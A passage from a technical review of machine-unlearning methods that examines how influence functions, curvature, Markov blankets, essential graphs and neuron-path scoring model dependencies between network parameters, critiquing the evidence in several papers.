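The removal update applies the influence function, a statistical tool for estimating how a fitted model would change if one data point counted for less. Researchers can check the estimate by retraining without the point. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) tested such estimates on data ranging from a small table of flower measurements to ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. The estimates were fairly accurate for small convolutional networks and often wrong for ResNet-50. Their accuracy also depended on the network's depth and width, the penalty on large weights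 and the choice of test image. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) considered the cause still unclear and re-examined how researchers validate the estimates. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still reports that the original form performs poorly in practice.

One problem is that the assumptions fail. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that a modern network has many optima and that training usually stops at a point that is not an optimum, so H is singular or has directions of negative curvature. The standard fix replaces H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs and leaves out the curvature of the outputs as a function of the weights. It then adds a constant λ to every diagonal entry, which is known as damping.

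Damping makes the matrix invertible but weakens compensation. With λ = 0.2 in the two-weight example, the step shrinks from (2.63, −2.37) to (1.38, −1.13). Nearly all the shrinkage is along the flat direction, because damping doubles the curvature there from 0.2 to 0.4 but raises it only from 3.8 to 4.0 along the steep direction.

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) proves that the repaired estimate also solves a different problem, a linearized version of the proximal Bregman response. This problem involves no retraining. It starts from the current weights and raises the loss on the chosen example, while penalizing changes to the network's outputs and weights. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts the same target for language models. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) estimates the effect of removing whole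 groups of examples and checks its estimates against this response rather than a retrained model.

So a good damped estimate doesn't show where retraining would lead. It might still describe unlearning in practice, since many methods do much the same thing. They start from the trained weights, raise the loss on the forget set, and try to keep the other outputs unchanged.

### Second-order updates on selected neurons

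*SIMU* (Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur, 2025) combines curvature with neuron selection. The method first scores neurons in a language model's feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process every word position separately. To score a neuron, it scales the neuron's activation up from zero in steps and adds up the gradients of the forget loss along the way. It then updates only the weights of the high-scoring neurons, plus all the attention weights, which carry information between word positions. The update lowers the loss on the retain set and raises it on the forget set. Its optimizer, Sophia, divides each weight's step by an estimate of the loss's curvature with respect to that weight.

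SIMU estimates the curvature for each weight with a running average of that weight's squared gradient. SIMU is called a second-order method, but this estimate is diagonal, so it contains no interactions between weights. The mask that freezes some neurons only limits which weights are updated and doesn't change the estimated curvature of the rest.

The two benchmarks are TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, and LUME, a mix of invented stories, fake personal details and real documents. The scores below combine forgetting, retention and resistance to a test for detecting the training data, and higher is better.

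| Benchmark and model | Neurons selected | Second-order, no selection | SIMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, LLaMA2-7B | 722 of 131,072 | 0.796 | 0.796 |
| LUME, LLaMA2-7B | 1,870 of 131,072 | 0.607 | 0.659 |
| TOFU, OLMo-1B | 29,554 of 32,768 | 0.824 | 0.844 |
| LUME, OLMo-1B | 23,089 of 32,768 | 0.728 | 0.740 |

On TOFU with LLaMA2-7B, selecting neurons raised the rate of exact answers from 72.25% to 78% on the retain set, but also from 10.25% to 20% on the forget set. Selection seems to have weakened the edit more than it improved its targeting. Agarwal and colleagues don't report results for a random mask of the same size, which would distinguish the two effects. In their sample answers, OLMo-1B responds to forgotten questions by repeating "16" over and over, which a model never trained on the material would not do.

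### Sorting memorized text from shared computation

Curvature may be more useful for explaining a network than for updating it. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used curvature to separate the weights a network uses to recite training text word for word from those it uses more generally.

Merullo and colleagues argue that memorization occupies directions of low curvature when the loss is averaged over many examples, even though earlier research had found that the loss on a single memorized example curves sharply. Suppose each of 1,000 examples has a private direction with a curvature of 100 for that example and zero for all the others. The average curvature along each private direction is 0.1, while a shared direction with a curvature of 1 for every example averages 1. Their argument also fits the removal update,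 which takes its longest steps where the loss on the remaining data is flat.

They computed K-FAC for OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, on about 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The eigenvectors of A and G split each weight matrix into components that can be ranked by curvature. At layer 22, memorized passages activated the flattest half of the directions 23.1% more strongly than ordinary text did. Ordinary text activated the sharpest tenth 26% more strongly than memorized passages did.

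The researchers then edited feed-forward weights in layers 23 to 25. They kept the components with the highest curvature, up to 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. They compared this method with Balanced Subnet, which uses a forget set to learn which individual weights to switch off, and with singular value decomposition (SVD), which ranks components by their size in the weight matrix and uses no data. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

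| | Memorized passages recited | Famous quotations recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Balanced Subnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

The quotations were not in Balanced Subnet's forget set, and it left most of them intact. The curvature edit removed most of them without a forget set, although the researchers used memorized passages to choose which layers to edit.

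SVD does as well on this model without measuring curvature, but the curvature edit has a clearer lead on other models. On the 1B version of OLMo-2, 27.7% of the quotations remained after the curvature edit, compared with 39.6% after SVD. Merullo and colleagues also trained an image classifier with random labels on 10% of its images, which it could only learn by memorizing. The curvature edit cut the classifier's use of those labels from 81.6% to 3.5%. The classifier then gave the correct label for 66.5% of the images, compared with 58.9% after SVD.

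The edit also damaged other abilities, mainly arithmetic and recall of facts. On OLMo-2 7B, accuracy was 95% to 106% of its original level on logical reasoning, 93% to 99% on questions with the source text supplied, 74% to 86% on questions the model had to answer from memory, and 66% to 74% on arithmetic. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same working as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell most on rare facts, with a 78% drop on the names of companies' chief executives.

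Merullo and colleagues found that tasks whose activations relied more on the flat directions lost more accuracy after the edit. Researchers can measure that reliance before editing, so it comes close to predicting collateral damage. The evidence is a visual match across four tasks, with no statistic for how well the prediction works. The edit acts on memorized material in general and offers no way to pick out one person's data. The researchers also expect that further training could bring the memorized material back.

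### Curvature and mechanisms

If interaction in the loss reveals how a network computes, components that interact strongly should belong to the same mechanism. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, a research note from the interpretability company Goodfire, Mayner tested this on 20 small networks whose correct grouping is known. He split the weights into simple components, grouped them by various measures of similarity, and scored each grouping on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

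Grouping components that mattered for the same inputs scored 0.99. Grouping them by K-FAC scored 0.25, and grouping them by a simpler Fisher measure that compares effects on the output scored −0.01. K-FAC similarity was higher for a pair from the same mechanism than for a pair from different mechanisms about 94% of the time, but most of this information about pairs was lost when they were combined into whole groups.

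A language model with 67 million parameters gave a similar result. One prompt was "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", with "her" as the next word. Switching on only the components selected using coactivation restored 99.9% of the lost log-probability of "her", while switching on only those selected using K-FAC restored 0.1%.

The ranking was different on 27 artificial networks with a planted grouping, where the Fisher measure scored 0.36, K-FAC 0.31 and coactivation zero. Mayner thinks coactivation failed to work there, however. His note has not been peer reviewed, but it gives a concrete reason to distinguish interacting in the loss from belonging to the same mechanism.

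### Local learning coefficients

The local learning coefficient avoids the problem of coordinates by measuring volume. Take all the weights near w* whose loss is within some small amount ε of the loss at w*, and let V(ε) be the volume they fill. The coefficient is

λ = −log₂( V(ε/2) / V(ε) ), in the limit as ε goes to zero.

In the two-weight example, the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill an ellipse with area proportional to ε. Halving ε halves the area, so λ = 1. In general, each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds ½ to λ, and each flat direction adds nothing. A direction in which the loss rises as x⁴ adds ¼. Its second derivative at the minimum is zero, so the Hessian can't distinguish it from a flat direction. Rotating or stretching the axes multiplies the volumes at ε and ε/2 by the same factor, so λ doesn't change. The drawback is that curvatures of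 3.8 and 0.2 count equally, and λ doesn't show which weights interact.

*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) notes that exact learning coefficients are hard to derive even for linear networks. Researchers instead estimate them by sampling weights near w* with noisy gradient descent, using a penalty to keep the samples close. The estimate is nβ times the amount by which the average sampled loss exceeds the loss at w*, where n is the number of examples and β sets how strongly the loss influences the sampling.

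In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) adapted the estimate to a single component of a network, by varying only that component's weights, and to chosen kinds of data. In a small language model, components with the same function had similar coefficients throughout training. Wang and colleagues caution that the method assumes the network is at a local minimum of the loss, and they trust the order of the estimates more than their values.

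*The Geometry of Forgetting*, another paper by Muhamed and Smith (2025), applied these coefficients to unlearning. The experiments used language models of 1, 8 and 28 million parameters, each with eight layers. The retain set was simple children's stories and the forget set was Harry Potter, and Muhamed and Smith estimated coefficients for every layer on both. Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set, lowered the coefficients in all layers alike, which they interpret as indiscriminate damage. Representation misdirection, which disturbs the activations at one chosen layer, had a more selective effect. The coefficients became similar across layers on the forget set but stayed different on the retain set, and the coefficient jumped at the layer where the method intervened.

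Finding that layer is a fair test, because the experimenters knew which layer it was. Anyone with the original model could probably find it more easily by comparing the two sets of weights. Muhamed and Smith also propose numerical measures of these patterns, such as how much the coefficient varies between layers. They report in their abstract that the patterns correlate with the overall results of unlearning, but three methods on three small models are a weak basis for prediction.

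Gradient ascent poses a further difficulty because it leaves the network at weights where the loss on the forget set is high. Samples drawn nearby will tend to drift toward lower loss, which lowers the estimated coefficient and can even make it negative. A falling coefficient on the forget set may therefore mean only that the weights are no longer near a minimum for that data, which we already knew.

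*REMIND* (Cohen, Nemcovsky and Mendelson, 2026) measures how the loss changes as the input text varies, with the weights fixed. The loss is flat around unlearned examples but forms sharply curved basins around retained examples and examples the model never saw. This distinguishes unlearned text from text the model never saw, but curvature over inputs gives no information about which weights depend on which.

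### How far the quadratic approximation reaches

Forgetting one image out of 50,000 multiplies its gradient by 1/49,999. Forgetting a class of 5,000 images multiplies their average gradient by 5,000/45,000, a factor about 5,600 times as large. The quadratic approximation then has to hold over a much longer step, and for a confident classifier it probably doesn't.

Suppose the loss on a retained image depends on a single score x through log(1 + e⁻ˣ). At x = 10, the network gives the right label a probability of 99.995%. An edit that lowers x to 0 reduces that probability to 50% and raises the loss to 0.693. The gradient and curvature at x = 10 predict a loss of only 0.0028, about 250 times smaller. The curvature is 0.000045 at x = 10 but 0.25 at x = 0, so measurements at the starting point make a damaging edit seem almost harmless. The same caution applies to the Fisher-information paper,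 *The Geometry of Forgetting*, which estimates the damage from a weight change δ as ½δᵀFδ, a formula that is exact only under a second-order approximation. The mode-connectivity experiments found that forgetting appears only after the weights have moved a certain distance, and this threshold is also easier to reconcile with this kind of curve than with a quadratic.

Large steps also raise the question of where the network should end up. A strictly convex quadratic has one minimum, whatever the order of training. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) studies models trained in several stages and finds that the result of unlearning with forget-set gradients alone depends on the order of those stages. No such method can match retraining in every case if it ignores the order. This result doesn't directly cover the removal update, which also uses the curvature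 of the remaining data, but the update assumes a single endpoint regardless of training order, and these models don't have one.

Curvature at the original weights is therefore a poor guide to where a large unlearning step ends up or how much damage it does. It can still help rank what is at risk. When Merullo and colleagues made a drastic edit, the tasks that relied most on flat directions lost the most performance. Recomputing the curvature along the way, as Sophia does, keeps each step local. But one has to carry out the unlearning to learn those curvatures, so the account of what changed is no longer a prediction.

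## Dependence modelled as conditional independence and as a graph across layers

The methods in this section start from a theory of how a network is organised, which measuring curvature does not require. Some assume that only a few weights matter to a given example, and others that knowledge follows particular routes through the layers. "Dependency" here therefore means either a statistical relation between the activations of units or a connection between units in different layers.

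A useful check for all of these methods is to remove the assumed structure and see whether the method would still edit the same weights. If it would, the structure doesn't explain the result.

### A block of weights that makes the rest uninformative

A Markov blanket for a variable is a set of other variables that, once known, make everything else uninformative about it. Suppose clouds cause rain and rain wets the street. Once you know whether it rained, looking at the clouds won't help you guess whether the street is wet, so rain is a Markov blanket for wetness.

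Mehta and colleagues assume that the weights of a trained network contain such a set for each training example. If z is the example to forget and P is a subset of the weights w, they want

z ⊥ w_rest | w_P,

which means that z is independent of the remaining weights once w_P is known. They then need to update only P, so the Newton step inverts a small block of the Hessian instead of the whole matrix.

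Independence is a relation between quantities that vary, but the example is one picture and the trained weights are one fixed list of numbers. Mehta and colleagues therefore create variation by adding random noise to the picture, 1,000 times in most of their experiments. For each noisy copy, they record the loss and the activation of every unit. They treat a unit and its incoming weights as one "slice" of the network, and use the unit's activation to represent those weights.

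They then need to measure how much one unit, B, helps to predict the loss when one already knows the activations of some other units, A. They start from an existing coefficient called CODEC, which is roughly

(variation in the loss that B explains once A is known) / (all variation in the loss that remains once A is known).

The coefficient is 0 if B adds nothing and 1 if A and B together determine the loss. To estimate it, the algorithm takes each noisy copy and finds the other copy with the most similar values of A, then the one with the most similar values of A and B together. If the second match's loss tends to be closer to that of the copy being matched, B carries extra information. Identical values make this search very slow, so Mehta and colleagues' version, L-CODEC, adds tiny random amounts to break ties.

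L-FOCI uses this coefficient to build the block greedily. It starts with the slice whose activation best predicts the loss, keeps adding the slice that contributes most given those already chosen, and stops when no slice contributes anything. The method then applies the Newton step only to the weights in the block and adds random noise for privacy.

With d weights in the network, m noisy copies and p weights in the block, the computation takes O(md + dm log m + p³) operations, compared with O(d³) for the full update. For a ResNet18 with 11 million weights, 1,000 noisy copies and a block of 4,608 weights (the number entering one channel in its last layers), that is about 220 billion operations. The full update needs about six billion times as many. But the p³ term grows quickly, and a block of ten such channels would take about 100 trillion operations.

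### What the Markov blanket leaves out

A set of units can be enough to predict the loss without including every unit that holds the information. If two units always have the same activation, either one adds no information once you know the other. L-FOCI therefore selects and edits only one, leaving the other intact. Omitting duplicates is sensible for prediction but not for erasure, which requires finding every copy.

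Greedy selection can also miss units that matter only in combination. Suppose the loss is high when two units agree and low when they disagree, and each is equally likely to be on or off. Neither unit alone predicts the loss, so a search that adds one unit at a time may stop before it finds the pair.

Using activations in place of weights causes a bigger problem. Mehta and colleagues point out that the outputs of successive layers form a Markov chain, so once you know one layer's output, the earlier layers add nothing to a prediction of the next. They also note that the parameters don't form such a chain, and that the effects of different parameters on an example may be strongly correlated.

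For a picture with a fixed label, the loss depends only on the network's final outputs. In a ten-class classifier, those ten numbers are therefore a Markov blanket for every picture, whatever the earlier layers contain. Updating only the final layer would satisfy the condition on activations and leave every earlier layer unchanged, as suppression does. L-FOCI won't necessarily choose the final outputs, since an earlier unit may track the loss better than any single output does. But the condition it tests allows that choice, and the paper doesn't break down the selected slices by layer.

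L-FOCI also needs only a trained network and a picture. It would return a block of weights even for a photograph the network was not trained on, because some units will always respond to noise in a way that varies with the loss. The block describes how the network processes pictures like this one, but it does not show whether training on this particular picture shaped those weights. One could investigate that by comparing the blocks for training pictures with the blocks for similar pictures that were not in the training data.

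Independence from the rest of the weights also doesn't mean that the rest should stay fixed. In the two-weight example from the last section, the second weight had to change to compensate for the first. If L-FOCI selected only the first weight, that weight's step would be the same as in the diagonal approximation. Updating only the selected block accounts for interactions within it but ignores those between the block and the other weights.

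### A proof that drops the connection between layers

Mehta and colleagues offer a lemma to justify leaving the other weights alone. Both L-FOCI's update and the full update leave some gradient on the retained data, and a smaller gradient means that the weights are closer to a minimum. According to the lemma, the difference between the two remaining gradients shrinks as 1/n², where n is the number of training examples.

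The proof considers three layers, of which only the middle one changes. Its output moves from a₂ to a₂ + δ, where δ is proportional to 1/n. The output of the third layer is then

L₃(a₂ + δ) = L₃(a₂) + L₃′(a₂)δ + terms of order δ².

The proof sets L₃′(a₂)δ to zero, on the grounds that the third layer has not changed and the model has converged. Only terms of order 1/n² remain.

This step seems to be a mistake. At convergence, small changes to the weights no longer reduce the average loss, but a layer still responds to its input. If the third layer multiplies its input by 3, raising that input by 0.001 raises the output by 0.003, however long the network has trained. With the missing term restored, the argument supports only a bound of order 1/n. The remaining gradient is also of order 1/n without any update, so the corrected bound doesn't show that L-FOCI's update is better than leaving the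 network unchanged.

The missing term describes how a change in one layer affects the next. The lemma was supposed to show that this dependency is small enough to ignore, but the proof assumes that it doesn't exist.

### What the experiments support

The method may still work without the lemma. On logistic regression, where the full update is feasible, Mehta and colleagues removed 1,000 random handwritten digits from MNIST and compared the weights L-FOCI selected with random selections of the same size. L-FOCI's selections left a larger gradient on the removed digits, which they take as a sign that those weights mattered more to the digits. This is a fair test of selection, but logistic regression has only one layer, so it can't test dependence across layers.

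They also tested L-FOCI on artificial data with a known Markov blanket. An earlier method found 87.5% of the true members in 516 seconds, with no false positives. L-FOCI found 83.3% in less than half a second, but its false-positive rate was 50%. It was about a thousand times faster but less reliable, even on data where a correct answer exists.

Larger models required further compromises. One model, a face recogniser that identifies 2,622 celebrities, has a layer of 25,088 by 4,096 weights. The Hessian for a single slice of that layer has about 629 million entries, and the Hessian block for a few slices didn't fit in memory. Mehta and colleagues therefore updated only the slice with the strongest dependence on the loss. As they removed more pictures of one person, accuracy on that person fell faster than on everyone else. But choosing a single slice doesn't involve conditioning on other slices,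 so the most demanding experiment didn't use a Markov blanket.

Another experiment removed pictures of one person from a network that recognises the same pedestrian across different cameras. Under a strict privacy setting (ε = 0.0005), the network tolerated fewer than ten removals. At ε = 0.1, it tolerated the removal of all the person's pictures with no noticeable loss of performance. The number of possible removals therefore depends heavily on how much noise the privacy setting requires. Maps of the network's activations changed for the removed person and stayed stable for others, which shows that the edit was selective. An edit that merely disrupted the person's signal in one place would produce the same pattern.

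Mehta and colleagues compare their method directly with K-FAC, the curvature approximation that keeps interactions within each layer. On a small MNIST network, they saw no change in validation metrics after the K-FAC update, while their own method unlearned the same examples. They conclude that K-FAC may need a different update rule. However, retraining without a few digits might also barely change those metrics, so comparing each updated network with a retrained one would be a better test of which update was right.

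Later work has kept parts of this approach without the Markov blanket. *Sharpness-Aware Parameter Selection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) also selects a small set of weights to update, but chooses them by the sharpness of the loss. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) uses statistical independence to evaluate an unlearned model rather than to select weights.

### The essential graph

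L-FOCI treats the whole network as one pool of slices. *Towards Efficient Target-Level Machine Unlearning Based on Essential Graph* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) explicitly describes relations between neighbouring layers. The goal is to remove one "target" from pictures that contain several, such as the person in a photograph of a person and a bus.

Their channel score comes from Grad-CAM, a technique for drawing heatmaps of the parts of a picture that influenced a classifier. The score of a channel for target t is the average gradient over all positions in the channel's output,

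α = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂Y_t/∂fᵢⱼ,

where Y_t is the network's output for the target, fᵢⱼ is the channel's activation at position (i, j), and Z is the number of positions. The method computes this from one picture per target. In each of the last few convolutional layers, it selects a fixed share of channels with the highest scores, often 10%.

The selected channels become the nodes of an "essential graph", and edges join nodes in adjacent layers. Xu and colleagues build one graph for each target and combine them with a balancing rule. If there are three targets, a channel gets +3 if it was selected for the target to be forgotten and −1 for each other target that also selected it. A channel used only for eyeglasses scores 3, while one used for eyeglasses and smiling scores 2. To forget eyeglasses, the method prunes the channels that score exactly 3. (Taken literally, the rule fails when there are two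 targets to forget, because a channel that serves both scores 6 and escapes.)

The main experiments use CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for attributes such as baldness. In one, the network had to forget whether a mouth was slightly open. Accuracy on that attribute fell from 92.50% to 0%, while accuracy on baldness fell only from 67.55% to 66.56%. In another, the network forgot eyeglasses and lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy on each of two other attributes.

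The retrained model in these comparisons scores 0% on everything, including baldness. Xu and colleagues treat every CelebA picture as containing every target, so retraining "without mouths" means deleting every picture, which leaves nothing to train on. The three other unlearning methods they tested also score 0% throughout, for much the same reason. These zeros show that deleting whole pictures is unsuitable for this task, but they don't provide a reference for successful unlearning. A better reference would be a network trained on all the pictures without the label for open mouths. It might still learn something about mouths to recognise smiles, and it would show how much of that information should remain after unlearning.

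A network with no information about mouths could still get a yes-or-no question right by guessing, so the 0% on the forgotten attribute also needs careful interpretation. It makes sense if the test counts only pictures with open mouths and the network always outputs "no", but then it doesn't show whether unlearning erased the information or suppressed it.

### Edges that make no difference

The graph's construction algorithm joins every selected channel in one layer to every selected channel in the next, regardless of the weights between them. If it selects 50 channels in each of two layers, it draws 2,500 edges, which could be drawn from the two lists of channels alone. *Towards Efficient Machine Unlearning Based on Explainable Techniques* (Xu, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, nevertheless describes the graph as capturing parameter dependencies, which would make it a direct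 attempt at what Zuo and colleagues suggested.

The pruning algorithm then reads only the values of the nodes. One could delete every edge and it would prune exactly the same channels.

The ablation experiments don't vary the edges either. Xu and colleagues compare pruning only the last layer with pruning several layers, with and without the balancing rule. Pruning only the last layer left some accuracy on the forgotten attribute. Pruning several layers without balancing reduced that accuracy to zero but damaged other attributes. In one setting, forgetting smiles reduced accuracy on eyeglasses to 81%. Pruning several layers with balancing removed the attribute and preserved the others. These experiments are good evidence for using several layers and for sparing shared channels.

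The list of channels has some explanatory value. The overlap between one attribute's channels and another's is known before any pruning, and it correctly indicated that removing the shared channels would do more damage. On ImageNet, pruning the few percent of channels that scored highest for one kind of fish sharply reduced accuracy on that fish, while pruning random or low-scoring channels hardly affected it. The balancing rule also spared more channels in the earlier of the pruned layers, which Xu and colleagues attribute to different targets sharing simple features such as textures. However, all of this comes from comparing lists and doesn't require a graph.

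### A path that passes through one layer

Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot Class Unlearning via Layer-wise Relevance Analysis and Neuronal Path Perturbation*, use the strength of connections to score neurons. Their starting point is layer-wise relevance propagation, which takes the network's output for a class and divides it among the neurons that contributed to it, one layer at a time. If an output of 6 comes from two neurons that contribute 4 and 2, their relevance scores are 4 and 2. The method then splits the 4 among the neurons in the layer below in the same way. In general, the relevance of neuron k is

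R_k = Σⱼ (a_k w_kj / Σ_k′ a_k′ w_k′j) Rⱼ,

where a_k is its activation, w_kj is the weight from k to neuron j in the next layer, and Rⱼ is the relevance of j. Unlike the edges of the essential graph, the weights between layers affect these scores.

Chang and colleagues compute the scores for a few dozen test-set pictures of the class to be forgotten, so they don't need the original training data. They count how often each neuron in one fully connected layer ranks among the most relevant, then set all incoming weights to zero for the neurons with the highest counts.

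They call this perturbing a neuronal path, but the edit disables neurons in a single layer rather than along a path from layer to layer. It also disables every route through those neurons, including routes that other classes use. If that layer sits just before the output, a neuron's relevance is essentially its activation times its weight to the class's output, so the method amounts to switching off the neurons that contribute most to that output.

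It does produce the intended outputs:

| Dataset | Forgotten class | Other classes | Other classes, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 97% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3% | 97% | 96% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 82% | 82% |
| mini-ImageNet | 0% | 83% | 83% |

Chang and colleagues argue that changing only the output layer would suppress the class without unlearning it. But changing the network one layer earlier has the same problem, because the layers before that are unchanged. Their heatmaps show that the edited MNIST network still picks out the main parts of a forgotten digit.

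The justification for the method, like the formula behind Top-K, leaves out interactions. Chang and colleagues write down a second-order term for pairs of neurons but drop it on the grounds that the changes are small. Setting all the incoming weights of 400 neurons to zero is not a small change. If two neurons can substitute for each other, that would first appear in the pair term.

### How much of a layer has to go

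Chang and colleagues use their results to suggest that a network with few classes to learn can represent each one redundantly, so more neurons must be disabled to remove a class. On CIFAR-10, disabling 10% of the neurons in the layer left 67% accuracy on the forgotten class, and disabling 20% left 11%. On CIFAR-100, with the same ResNet-50 architecture, disabling 10% left 1%.

There is a simpler explanation than this hypothesis about how neurons depend on one another. A classifier reports whichever class has the highest output. With 99 other classes instead of nine, the forgotten class has to lose less of its output before another class overtakes it. The share of neurons one has to disable may therefore reflect the margin between outputs rather than the number of copies of the knowledge. One could distinguish the two explanations by measuring how much the class's own output falls with each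 neuron removed, regardless of which class the classifier reports.

They also take the overlap between classes as evidence that each class has a distinct path, although the classes share a good many neurons. On CIFAR-10, each class had a list of 400 strongly relevant neurons in a layer of about 2,000. No neuron was on all ten lists, but ten random lists of that size would almost never have a neuron in common either. Two random lists would share about 80 neurons, while the most similar pair of classes shared 178. In the mini-ImageNet network, one neuron was on the lists of nine classes out of ten, although each list covered only about a tenth of the layer.

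Average accuracy on the other classes barely fell despite this sharing, so either those classes have enough other neurons to compensate or losses in a few of them don't show in the average. If overlap explains collateral damage, the classes that share the most neurons with the forgotten class should lose the most accuracy. Chang and colleagues have the measurements to test this, but they report only the average over all remaining classes.

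### Scoring neurons together

In newer methods, dependence does affect the choice of weights. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) object in *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models* that scoring neurons one at a time ignores how information flows between layers. Their method, MIP-Editor, works on language models that accept both images and text. It builds a path from the first layer onward, adding from each layer the neuron that gives the path so far the highest score. To score a path on text, it adds up gradients much as SIMU does for a single neuron, but it scales up all the path's neurons together. A neuron's rank therefore depends on the neurons chosen before it.

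Oddly, the formula as printed multiplies the sum of the activations on the path by the sum of the gradients, instead of multiplying each activation by its own gradient. Suppose the path so far has a total activation of 2 and a total gradient of 0.5. A candidate neuron with an activation of 10 and no effect on the output, and so a gradient of 0, would give the path a score of 12 × 0.5 = 6. A candidate with an activation of 1 and a gradient of 1 would give 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, so the search would pick the neuron with no effect.

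MIP-Editor then sets the selected neurons' activations to zero and retrains only those neurons. This retraining pushes the model's internal response to the forget set in a random direction and preserves its responses to the retain set. The table gives accuracy on questions about images from two benchmarks, before and after forgetting 5% of the data.

| Model and benchmark | Forget set | Retain set |
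|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, MLLMU-Bench | 39.2% → 4.8% | 37.7% → 58.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, CLEAR | 72.3% → 3.2% | 73.4% → 24.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, MLLMU-Bench | 56.8% → 38.4% | 51.6% → 47.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, CLEAR | 44.7% → 6.4% | 43.5% → 52.7% |

MANU, which scores neurons individually, hardly reduced accuracy on any of these forget sets. This gives some support to selecting neurons by path, but the two methods also edit the selected neurons differently. The retain scores show how much the extra training contributes, rising well above the original model's in two cases and falling by two-thirds in another. Applying MIP-Editor's training to neurons selected one at a time would isolate the effect of the path.

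*PruneForget* (Tai, Zheng and Yeh, 2026) uses a dependency that certainly exists. Deleting a channel leaves the weights that read it in the next layer without input, so they have to be removed along with the channel's own weights. PruneForget groups weights by such links in the network's computation. It scores each group by the size of its gradient on a forgetting objective relative to its gradient on the retain set, and prunes high-scoring groups more readily. This structure passes the check from the start of this section, because different groups would lead to different edits.

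But the links come from the architecture, so the groups would be the same for any forget set, and even for an untrained network. They explain why certain weights have to be removed together to make the network smaller, but not where the network stores a piece of knowledge.

It is also hard to tell from the outputs whether the groups helped with forgetting. When Tai and colleagues removed a random 10% of CIFAR-10 from a ResNet18, a retrained and then pruned network misclassified 6.03% of the forgotten images. Pruning the original network without a separate unlearning step gave 5.15%, and the resulting network differed from the retrained one by an average of only 0.43 points across three accuracy measures.

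### Cutting connections instead of units

L-FOCI and neuronal path perturbation select weights to edit, but their results don't show that a dependency explains the effect of the edit. The essential graph explains a little about collateral damage, but only through its lists of channels. Dependence influences what MIP-Editor and PruneForget select, but whether it explains what the network forgot is still an open question.

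Knowing the connections between units could in principle explain things that a list of units can't. Suppose an image classifier has a unit that detects stripes, and the outputs for zebras and for pedestrian crossings both depend on it. The balancing rule would spare the unit because of this shared dependence, and pruning it would damage both outputs. Someone who knew the connections could cut only the weight from the stripe unit to the zebra output, and predict that recognition of crossings would be unaffected. They could also predict that restoring that weight would make the classifier recognise zebras again, because the unit still responds to their stripes.

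One could test this on a real network by keeping the channels that Xu and colleagues select and cutting connections between them in two copies of the network. One copy would lose the strongest connections, and the other would lose random connections between the same channels, chosen so that the total effect on activations is the same. If both copies forgot the target equally well and kept the same other abilities, the pattern of connections would explain nothing beyond what the list of channels explains.

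The closest available evidence comes from *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025), which compares ways of directly disabling parts of a language model. One method removes whole neurons that are active on the forget task and inactive on the retain task. Another removes single weights, scoring each by the product of the activations before and after it. Removing single weights worked "dramatically better". This favours targeting connections over targeting whole neurons, but removing single weights is also a finer edit, which might have worked better with any reasonable score. Gradient-based training located the places to change more precisely than either method, without explicitly modelling dependencies among units.

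## Tracing stored knowledge through a language model

Choosing which connections to cut requires knowing which ones the network uses to produce a given fact. Interpretability researchers have studied this mainly in language models, by changing something inside the model while it completes a sentence and measuring how the completion changes. In this section, a "dependency" between parameters means that they belong to the same mechanism, here the one that recalls a fact.

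### How a transformer recalls a fact

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token of the text, and every layer adds to it:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output.

The hidden state is therefore the sum of everything the layers have added so far, and each layer takes this sum as input. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's hidden state to assign a probability to every possible next token.

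Attention moves information between tokens, using several heads in each layer. For each token, a head computes weights for only that token and the ones before it, then adds a weighted mix of information from their hidden states to the token's own hidden state.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is another name for the feed-forward block. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, describe a common view of it as a store of keys and values:

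MLP output = Σᵢ cᵢvᵢ, where cᵢ = f(kᵢ · x).

Here x is the hidden state and f is a nonlinear function. The key kᵢ is the list of weights entering neuron i, and the value vᵢ is the list of weights leaving it. Suppose a neuron's key matches the hidden state for "Space Needle", giving c = 2. If its value raises the score of "Seattle" by 1.5 per unit of c, the neuron adds 2 × 1.5 = 3 to that score.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, worked out how these parts combine. They studied about 1,200 facts in each of two models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). For a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", they found three steps:

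1. Early MLP layers add many facts about the subject to the hidden state of its last token.
2. Attention carries the relation ("is owned by") to the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention heads in later layers pick out the matching fact ("Apple") from the subject's hidden state and copy it to the last token.

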